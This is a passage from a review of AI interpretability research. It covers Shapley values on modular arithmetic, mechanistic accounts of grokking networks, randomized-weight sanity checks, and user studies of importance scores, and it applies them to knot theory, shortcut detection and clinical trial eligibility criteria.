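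They call the Lorenz system "a best case" because it has three variables and exact equations. They say nobody has tested whether the same gap appears in working forecast models, but their review describes two comparisons of large AI weather models with conventional ones. In a study of the storm Xynthia, both kinds of model linked the storm's growth to the same narrow band of moist air. In another study, the AI model GraphCast overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten, even though the researchers calculated the model's derivatives exactly.

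### Arithmetic on a clock

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 71 gives 171 − 113 = 58. Researchers have trained many small networks on this task. It is an extreme test for importance scores because knowing only one input doesn't narrow down the answer at all.

Suppose a network has learned the task perfectly, and we want to explain why it answers 58 for $a = 100$ and $b = 71$. Let the output be 1 if the network answers 58 and 0 otherwise, and let the baseline be all 12,769 pairs of inputs, equally likely. With nothing known, the expected output is 1/113. Learning that $a$ is 100 leaves it at 1/113, because $b$ could still take the answer anywhere. The same is true of learning only $b$, and with both known the output is 1. The Shapley values are therefore

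$$\phi_a = \phi_b = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{113} - \tfrac{1}{113}\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{113}\right) = \tfrac{56}{113} \approx 0.496$$

The calculation doesn't depend on the specific inputs, 100 and 71, so every pair of inputs gets the same explanation. It doesn't depend on addition either, since a network that subtracts would answer 29 for these inputs and each input would still score 56/113. The scores would also be the same for any network whose answer takes all 113 possible values as one input varies and the other stays fixed.

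Other scores also fail to distinguish addition from subtraction. Shuffling either input cuts the accuracy from 100% to under 1% for both operations. An interaction score gives each input alone 0 and the pair 112/113, which shows that the inputs work only as a pair, but these numbers are the same for both operations too. If we explain the numerical answer instead, each input scores half the difference between the answer and the average answer, 56, under either operation.

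These scores are all correct, and a short explanation also exists: the output is the sum of the inputs, minus 113 if the sum reaches 113. That explanation is short because the rule is simple, not because most of the inputs are irrelevant, so a method that can only rank inputs cannot express it.

### What researchers found inside the networks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned modular addition. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. They found that the networks turn numbers into angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps, which use a few "key frequencies" $k$, each with a corresponding $\omega = 2\pi k/113$.

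1. Represent $a$ by $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$, a point on a circle. Do the same for $b$.
2. Add the two angles with the identity $\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$ and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For every possible answer $c$, compute $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. Add up the results for all the key frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

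Wrapping at 113 needs no extra step, because moving 113 positions makes a whole number of turns. Using several frequencies helps separate the right answer from wrong ones. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 with $k = 1$ alone, almost as high as the correct answer, but −0.61 with $k = 40$. To subtract, a network could use the same procedure with the second angle reversed, which changes a few signs in step 2.

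Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the networks' weights and activity, and by deleting particular frequencies to see what stopped working. The account also helped explain grokking, a pattern in which these networks first memorize their examples and only much later, and apparently suddenly, start to answer new pairs correctly. By tracking the trigonometric parts separately, they found that these parts had been growing gradually all along. The sudden improvement came when training removed what the network had memorized.

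Nanda and colleagues' account of the procedure may be right about the networks they examined, but later work found that it doesn't describe every network that can add. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts, Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the "clock" and found that some networks learn a different one, which they called the "pizza". A single network can also run several procedures in parallel. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs, can solve the task without these trigonometric identities.

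Earlier researchers looked for key frequencies in networks that multiply, found all the frequencies at once, and concluded that these networks use a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the researchers' mathematical tool, which suits addition but not multiplication. Using a suitable tool, the paper finds that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 has an orderly method, which is to convert multiplication into addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For instance, 81 is 3⁴ and 17 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, or 21.

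### The case for explaining mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that anyone who has to rely on a complex AI system needs to know how its parts work together. They describe most current research as "divide-and-conquer", with a separate method for each question, such as LIME for one decision or a counterfactual for another. They think no number of such results can provide an understanding of the whole system. They want researchers to work like biologists, breaking the system into working parts, proposing a function for each part and testing those proposals by experiment.

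CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as important doesn't explain why it outweighs the fruit in the model's classification. Researchers who examined CLIP's internal units found some that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other pictures.

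Chris Olah and colleagues studied how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. They generated pictures that strongly activated particular units, traced the connections back to the input, and tested the units on photographs and artificial curves. They then set the weights of a new network by hand to match the design they believed they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did. The curve detector has about 50,000 parameters, but its design can be described in a few sentences. Simple stripe detectors feed line detectors, and line detectors and early curve detectors feed the full curve detectors.

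Modular addition supports much of this argument. With the trigonometric account, people can answer questions that they can't answer with importance scores, such as what will happen if someone deletes one frequency. But someone who only wants to know how the network's answer depends on its inputs needs only "add and wrap around". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts and say that the right level of description depends on what people want to do with it. The CLIP example is also not quite as one-sided as Kästner and Crook suggest. A highlighted label wouldn't explain the mistake, but an alert user who saw it would think to try other labels.

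Kästner and Crook also answer several objections. One is that large models are too complex. They reply that the same patterns recur throughout a network and that researchers can automate some of the work. This may be true, but GPT-3, their example of a large model, has as many parameters as 3.5 million curve detectors. Another objection is that biologists still don't understand the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that AI researchers have complete access to their systems and can run any experiment they like. That is not very reassuring, because Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip but lacked the idea of an adder, just as the researchers who studied multiplication lacked the right mathematical tool.

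Kästner and Crook's answer to the effort this work takes is that findings should transfer from one system to another. The evidence from the arithmetic networks is mixed. Knowledge of the clock procedure carried over from addition to multiplication once someone found the right way to apply it, but the procedure doesn't describe all the networks that add. Kästner and Crook expect their approach to work alongside importance scores, and accept that it may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high.

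### From small systems to large ones

A failure in a small system carries over to a larger one that shares its cause. The list of necessary transistors was uninformative because each circuit served many programs, and large networks also reuse their parts for many tasks. The Shapley values for modular addition were uninformative because neither input meant anything alone. Few real datasets are that extreme. A bank can predict repayment to some extent from income alone, so we can't judge from the addition example how much the scores for a loan model conceal. The Lorenz network had wrong slopes where they barely reduced its accuracy, and that could happen in any model trained only to predict accurately.

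Successes on known systems are harder to extend to unknown ones. Higgs and colleagues could match each method to a reference because they had the equations, and Nanda and colleagues could recognize the trigonometry because they already understood addition. Someone studying a network that predicts disease has neither the equations nor a prior understanding of the computation.

### Networks that have learned nothing

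Nobody knows the right explanation of a large language model, but researchers can easily make a network for which some explanations must be wrong. If they replace all of a network's weights with random numbers, the network retains nothing it learned from its training data, so any learned knowledge a method still seems to find there is a false positive.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by randomizing the weights of trained image classifiers and comparing the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but a popular variant called guided backpropagation produced nearly the same maps. A map that barely changes when the weights are randomized can't show what the network learned. It may look convincing because it traces the outlines of objects in the photograph.

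Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the problem affects almost every way of explaining a network, including the search for mechanisms. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested so many spots in its brain, without correcting for chance, that some appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

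Researchers fed 300 film reviews to BERT, a language model, with random weights. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a label from a network's internal activity. The probe could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance. Random weights scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, so a probe can learn which scrambled words go with praise.

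As a first remedy, they propose a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized copies, and measure how well each explanation does. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized copies that do at least as well as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

A small $p$ means random weights would rarely produce such a good result. Méloux and colleagues ran this test with 20 randomized copies of each model. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomized copies. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers could be distinguished from them. In a third test, the final layers of another language model encoded where places are on a map clearly better than their randomized versions did.

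With 20 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, which barely meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing all 12 of BERT's layers carries the multiple-testing risk that the salmon experiment demonstrated, and a strict correction for it would require at least 239 copies.

Méloux and colleagues suggest judging importance scores by how well they match the effects of real changes to the inputs. By that measure, a good method should do as well on a random network as on a trained one, since both are functions with inputs and outputs. A test that requires better results on the trained network would therefore reject accurate scores. Such a test suits claims about what a network has learned, such as "this layer encodes sentiment". To check whether scores describe a particular network correctly, it makes more sense to test whether they change when the network does, as Adebayo and colleagues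 did.

Méloux and colleagues call the randomized test "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. They propose treating an explanation as an estimate. Researchers would state which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, then report how uncertain it is.

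Modular arithmetic shows why the choice of questions matters. Shapley values alone can't distinguish modular addition from subtraction. Asking what happens when $a$ goes up by one doesn't help, because both answers go up by one. Asking the same about $b$ does, because the sum goes up and the difference goes down. But no question about inputs and outputs can distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because both always give the right answer. To tell those two apart, researchers have to change something inside the network.

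## Experiments on what people learn from importance scores

Researchers usually test whether people learn anything from importance scores by asking them to predict a model's outputs, a method called forward simulation. The predictions are easy to check because the researchers can run the model.

### Highlights with a known error

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how correct an explanation has to be before people learn from it. They invented the data and the classifier, so they knew the right explanation exactly. Each case was a jagged line of 200 points, made by adding a bump 30 points wide to a line that wandered at random. The simulated AI put the line in Class A if the bump was a peak and in Class B if it was a valley. The random wandering produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily spot the bump. A coloured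 band showed where the bump was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the band sideways so that it only partly overlapped the bump. Participants could not directly check the band's accuracy, although Sullivan argues that people who rely on a simplification need to know where it departs from the truth. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, first classified 20 training cases and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then classified 20 test cases without seeing the answers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The intervals in the table were calculated from the standard deviations in the paper.

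| Overlap with the bump | People | Average test accuracy | 95% confidence interval | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 62–76% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 57–68% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 51–58% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 49–56% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% overlap than with perfect highlights (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower with 55% overlap (9.0 to 24.0). The result for 85% was inconclusive, since the interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference. Baer and colleagues think this pattern suggests a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But accuracy at 70% was already close to chance and couldn't fall much further, so a steady decline that levelled off at chance would look much the same.

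The averages combine people who learned to predict the AI with people who didn't. With perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate highlights therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

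Fewer than half the participants who saw perfect highlights succeeded, even though the rule involved one simple feature and they had 20 rounds of feedback. The study can't explain why the others failed. One clue is that 23 people across the four groups, when asked what the AI looked for, described only the coloured band and not the line underneath it. The study also can't show how much the highlights helped compared with no highlights, because every group saw some.

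### Right answers from the wrong rule

Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect highlights, 12 correctly said that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the line's overall trend, and two named no pattern. Luck is unlikely to explain the good predictions, because someone guessing would get at least 16 of 20 right only 0.6% of the time.

Among the 51 people with perfect highlights, 23 could predict the AI's answers, 14 could name its rule and 12 could do both. So 24% of the group understood a very simple classifier if understanding requires both abilities, and 49% did if either one is enough.

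The nine people who named the wrong rule may have learned the right one without being able to state it, or they may have learned a different rule that gave the same answers. For example, a line usually rises into a peak and falls into a valley, so "Class A if the line rises at the left edge of the band" would work well when the band is in the right place. If the band covered only the right half of a peak, the line would slope down inside it and this rule would give the wrong answer, but someone who knew to look for a peak might still spot the peak.

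The difference between these possibilities matters if understanding means being able to answer what-if questions about new cases. A rule that works by coincidence will pass any test of similar cases but fail when conditions change. To tell the two apart, researchers would need test cases where the rules give different answers.

Asking people to state the rule is a useful but imperfect second test. Baer and colleagues point out that abstract patterns are hard to describe, and that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct without showing much understanding. People who named the rule also didn't always predict well. At 85% overlap, 17 people named it, but only eight of them got at least 16 test cases right.

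### Where to look and what to look for

Earlier experiments used photographs. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and asked them to learn how image classifiers behaved. Participants went through three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. During training they saw the classifier's answers, and some also saw maps from one of six importance methods. Nobody saw the maps during the tests.

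One of these classifiers, like the one in Fleisher's example, told huskies from wolves by backgrounds such as snow. By the last round, people who had trained without maps predicted 63% of its answers, while people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84%. Grad-CAM highlights the regions that a network's later layers respond to. In a second task, with leaves from two plant families, people who had trained without maps predicted 79% of the answers, and people who had trained with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, predicted 86%. In the third task, the classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and none of the six methods reliably helped people predict its answers.

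Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show which part of an image a classifier uses, but not what about that part matters. Highlighted snow is enough to reveal the husky classifier's rule, but a highlighted ear on each of two foxes doesn't show which ear shape belongs to which species. Consistent with this explanation, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This correlation covers only three tasks, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

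They also measured faithfulness with a form of pixel flipping and checked whether more faithful maps were more useful. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. But the six methods' maps also differed in appearance and complexity, so this result doesn't show that correctness is unimportant. When Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlights, accuracy fell.

### Passing the test by adding up the bars

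Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the tests because an explanation can give away the answer. Signed importance scores, which show whether each feature pushes the output up or down, are especially likely to do so. For example, a reader can predict the output by adding up the SHAP scores, without looking at the features.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's answers on one of three datasets, each with five features and two possible answers. Some participants trained with signed scores, some with a simpler chart that showed only how strongly features supported the prediction, and some with no scores. Those who had trained with scores took the test both with and without them.

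| Dataset | Signed scores on screen | Signed scores removed | Never saw any scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 86% | 80% | 68% |
| Forest cover | 95% | 57% | 58% |
| Wine quality | 84% | 67% | 61% |

On the forest data, people predicted 95% of the answers while they could see the scores, but without them they did no better than people who had never seen any. The paper reports that training with either kind of score generally led to significantly better predictions after the scores were removed. However, its detailed tests show a significant advantage in only one of six comparisons, for the simpler chart on the wine data.

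To find out how people read the scores, the researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud. Everyone who saw signed scores eventually added the bars or compared the largest ones. Students who saw the simpler chart varied more in their approaches. Some worked out each feature's direction from earlier cases and then added up the bars. Others looked at the most important features and tried to remember a case with similar values. A few looked for patterns in the scores, such as whether one wine ingredient had a longer bar than another, and ignored how much of each ingredient the wine contained.

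The researchers turned these approaches into a cognitive model, meaning a program that imitates how people reason. In the basic version, a simulated reader remembers earlier cases and lets them vote on the new one. Each remembered case has a weight of

$$\frac{e^{-\alpha d}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

where $d$ is how much it differs from the new case, $\alpha$ is how sensitive the reader is to differences, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the reader saw it. A case from four times as long ago counts half as much, and very faint memories drop out. The strategies differ in which features or scores the reader stores and compares.

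The researchers fitted the model to participants' answers to estimate which strategy each person used. When participants saw the simpler chart, a strategy that ignores the chart fit best in 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. After the researchers removed the signed scores, 32% to 65% of people seemed to reconstruct them from memory, while the rest relied on a few familiar features.

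These estimates are rough because each relies on only 18 answers. The cognitive model gave participants' answers a higher probability than three standard machine-learning models did. But on a measure that penalizes adjustable parameters, two of those simpler models did better when participants could see signed scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using the cognitive model to generate hypotheses, then testing them on real people.

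### Asking people to change the outcome

A rejected loan applicant already knows the decision and needs to work out how to change it. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested this ability directly with 340 people and two datasets, one on wine and one on mushrooms. Participants first predicted a neural network's answers in 40 cases. In another 40, they had to change one of six features to flip the network's answer.

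Some participants saw the weights of a linear model that approximated the network, some saw a small decision tree, and some saw a mixture. The weights apply to every case, so they are more like the bank's formula in the loan example than a list of scores for one applicant.

On the wine data, people who had learned the weights correctly predicted 72% of the network's answers with the weights hidden, but flipped its answer in only 44% of attempts. People with the tree correctly predicted 75% of the answers when it was on screen, but flipped one in only 27% of attempts. On the mushroom data, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people flipped the answer.

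A guess is more likely to be right when predicting one of two answers than when looking for a change that works, so the drop exaggerates how much harder the second task is. The explanations may also have caused some of the failures. Both were approximations of the network, and in simulations with a cognitive model, changes succeeded more often when they went well past the point where the answer should have flipped according to the explanation. A participant could therefore follow an explanation correctly and still fail. Even so, predicting the network's answers correctly was clearly not enough to show that people knew how to change them.

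### A language model as the reader

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of a human reader. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions.

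Some explanations were importance scores put into words, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence. Others were rationales that the models wrote themselves. The table shows how much each explanation increased the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Gain across the three models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
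| Sentence with the highest importance score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification the model wrote with its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring text, reworded by another language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The importance scores were useful when they picked out whole sentences but almost useless when they picked out single words. A model's own reasoning helped most, but much of the information in it wasn't specific to that model. Reasoning written by Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned the office in the second question. That would help predict the answer of any model that read the passage carefully.

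In a second test, Hong and Roth trained smaller models to imitate the original ones, with or without their explanations. Only the step-by-step reasoning consistently helped, so the advantage of highlighted sentences depended on the test. They do not settle how closely a language model's predictions match those of a human reader.

### Heatmaps that help experts

The best evidence that highlights help people comes from experts doing their own jobs. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran one experiment at a Siemens factory and another with radiologists. The factory workers each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, with about 10 seconds per picture, and the radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All participants saw an AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen half also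 saw a heatmap highlighting the suspicious areas.

Heatmaps raised the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3), compared with the score alone. The tasks were realistic, and better AI predictions can't explain the gains, because in each experiment the people with heatmaps and those without had the same AI.

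But Senoner and colleagues measured how well people inspected images, not how well they understood the AI. A heatmap shows a worker where to look, and she can then decide whether a component is missing without knowing how the AI found the spot or what it would do with a different board. The highlights help her because she already knows what a defect looks like, whereas the participants who saw jagged lines had to work out what the highlighted shape meant.

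Professionals who work with tables of numbers seem to benefit less. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. They tested eight versions of the Shapley value against giving no explanation. No version reliably made people's decisions more accurate, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate gains or losses.

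### Feeling that one understands

Three of the eight versions did raise the odds that those reviewers reported greater confidence, by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say explanations consistently increased confidence, but for two versions, including the marginal one, the estimated increase was small and could easily be due to chance. They warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a reason to worry about this, but it doesn't show that people followed the model's mistakes more often.

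In the experiment with jagged lines, people's sense of understanding also outlasted their ability to predict as the highlights got worse. With perfect highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group as a whole did little better than guessing. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the highlights were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but most of the correlations were close to zero when they weren't. Asking people whether they understand is least informative for those who don't, because even with perfect highlights, ratings were barely related to accuracy among people who got fewer than 16 cases right.

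Doctors may judge an explanation by whether they agree with it. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of SHAP with 112 clinicians and developers, in which the developers emphasized the model's interpretability and the clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports workshops and a pilot study in which clinicians said that explanations of individual cases increased their trust in a model, particularly when the key features matched what they already knew. They also said that the charts could be confusing and slow to read, especially when they had to work out how several features together had led to a diagnosis. Trust based on a match with prior knowledge depends on plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness, and a faithful chart should look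 wrong to a doctor if the model relies on the wrong features.

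## What importance scores have contributed in research practice

A researcher who uses importance scores to look for something new has to find out whether the ideas they lead to are true, because she can't judge the scores by whether they match what she already knows. In mathematics she may be able to prove such an idea, and one of the clearest successes for importance scores comes from knot theory.

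### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number, and others are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues, a team of mathematicians and DeepMind researchers, looked for a link between the two kinds.

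1. They calculated about a dozen geometric measurements for millions of knots and trained a neural network to predict the signature from them. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% by chance.
2. They scored each measurement by the average size of the gradient of the network's error, and retrained the network ten times to see how much the scores varied. Three measurements stood out: a number $\lambda$ and the two parts of a complex number $\mu$. Together they describe the shape of a surface that surrounds the knot like a tube.
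3. They trained another network on those three measurements alone, and it predicted just as well.
4. The mathematicians combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of $\lambda/\mu$. A straight-line fit to the slope alone also predicted 78% of signatures.
5. They conjectured that twice the signature differs from the slope by less than a constant times the volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this.
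6. They generated about 36,000 knots of an unusual kind to look for exceptions, and found some.
7. They corrected the conjecture and proved it.

The theorem applies to hyperbolic knots, which include most knots:

$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| \le c\,\frac{\text{vol}}{\text{inj}^3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, $c$ is a constant, vol is the volume and inj is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its narrowest point. For the knot 12a52, the slope is −18.6 and the signature is −8, so twice the signature is within 3 of the slope.

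Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain why the simpler conjecture fails. When three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are twisted together, each full twist changes the slope by about −9 but twice the signature by only about −8, so after 100 twists the gap between them has grown by about 100. The volume stays below a fixed limit for any number of twists, so no constant multiple of it can always cover the gap. The injectivity radius shrinks as twists are added, and dividing the volume by the cube of this radius makes the bound large enough.

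The mathematicians used the gradient scores to decide which measurements to examine. Training another network on only three measurements then tested whether the omitted ones mattered, which a ranking alone can't do. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the result "decisive evidence" that those three contain almost all the information about the signature. That was true of the knots in the dataset but not of the twisted knots, and the theorem needed two of the omitted measurements to cover them.

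The scores also didn't show how the three measurements combine. If $\mu = a + bi$, the slope is $\lambda a/(a^2 + b^2)$, so increasing $\lambda$ raises the slope when $a$ is positive and lowers it when $a$ is negative. The mathematicians found this formula by thinking about the geometry. To prove the theorem, they constructed a surface with the knot as its edge, bounded the surface's complexity in terms of the volume and the injectivity radius, and used an older theorem to calculate the signature from the surface. Most of the understanding came from the formula and the proof.

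Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough to find the three measurements, since there were only about a dozen candidates and plenty of data. He gives the network more credit for the team's other result, which concerns a 40-year-old conjecture that a certain short polynomial can be calculated from a certain graph. These graphs can have hundreds of thousands of nodes. Gradient scores picked out one type of connection more often than expected, which surprised the mathematicians and led them to a way of splitting the graph. They proved that some split of this kind always gives the right polynomial, but they did not show how to find it from the graph alone, so the conjecture remained open.

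AI systems now prove research-level theorems themselves, so these cases are of historical interest. They still show that researchers can start a successful investigation from a short list of features, even if the list explains nothing by itself.

### Shortcuts in image models

Importance scores have also helped people find shortcuts, meaning features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. In the standard example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed the classifier's predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course, then added LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

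The students knew what a wolf looks like, so they could see that snow was the wrong thing to rely on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also work when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a network relied on the added signal, they put the signal on images that the network had placed in other classes. They classed the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class that had carried the signal in training, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

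A user who looks only at images without the tag won't see it highlighted. When the tag was present, the four gradient-based methods highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that didn't use it. The table shows how closely the maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score above 0.75 means high similarity, and two random images score close to 0.

| Images | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
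|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

For dogs, the maps barely distinguished a faulty network from a sound one. All four methods also struggled to reveal reliance on the blurred background, which isn't a distinct object that a map can highlight. Real shortcuts can also lack a distinct object. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used.

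They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), after warning some of them about possible shortcuts. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw no explanation. The maps may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects the output.

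Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from faulty and normal networks on images without the tag. They argue that a user won't notice a problem if the two sets of maps look alike. Yet the maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to it by their own guideline. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this kind of comparison and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. These results are compatible because a researcher with both networks could detect traces of a shortcut in the maps, while a hospital with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with.

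Someone who already suspects a shortcut can query the model directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added the tag to other images.

### Eligibility criteria in clinical trials

Strict eligibility criteria slow recruitment to clinical trials and exclude patients who might benefit. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to judge which criteria lung cancer trials could relax. Their method, Trial Pathfinder, imitates a trial using ordinary patient records. It selects patients who meet a given set of criteria and compares those who received the new treatment with those who received the alternative. The criteria are the features, and the output is the hazard ratio, the death rate under the new treatment divided by the rate under the alternative. A ratio below 1 favours the new treatment.

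Bilodeau and colleagues criticize the study for concluding that criteria with Shapley values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". An invented trial with two criteria shows why this doesn't follow:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Criterion A raises the hazard ratio by 0.10 when added before B and lowers it by 0.10 when added after B, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both would raise the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80. Researchers can test the effect of dropping A directly by recalculating the ratio with B but without A. To drop several criteria, they need to recalculate it with all of them removed together.

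The conclusion about lung cancer may still have been right. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites a simulation of lung cancer trials in which different combinations of criteria produced similar hazard ratios. The simulation is much better evidence than a score near zero because it compared the combinations themselves.

Two later studies adapted the method and ran the direct test. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* covers nine trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and bases the hazard ratio on disease progression or death. In one of its two databases, the researchers removed an average of two criteria per trial. The hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.12 and didn't rise in any trial, so removing the criteria didn't make the treatments look less effective.

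However, the imitation trials often disagreed with the real ones. All nine real trials favoured the new treatment, with hazard ratios from 0.37 to 0.79. With the original criteria applied as far as the records allowed, five of the nine imitations had ratios above 1. For the CASTOR trial, the real ratio was 0.39 and the imitation's was 1.08. A Shapley value can therefore be correct about a criterion's effect in the imitation but wrong about its effect in the real trial. The choice of database could also change the conclusion about a criterion. One database supported removing the exclusion of patients with HIV in five of eight trials, while the other was inconclusive.

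In *Data-driven trial design*, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to trials of the drug dupilumab for asthma and for COPD, a chronic lung disease. Here the output was the rate of flare-ups with the drug divided by the rate without it. They kept only criteria with negative Shapley values, those that on average made the drug look more effective.

| | Real trial | Imitation, all available criteria | Imitation, selected criteria |
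|---|---|---|---|
| COPD: criteria | 47 | 29 | 9 |
| COPD: patients | 939 | 4,333 | 118,739 |
| COPD: ratio | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Asthma: criteria | 38 | 21 | 10 |
| Asthma: patients | 954 | 115,761 | 219,580 |
| Asthma: ratio | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

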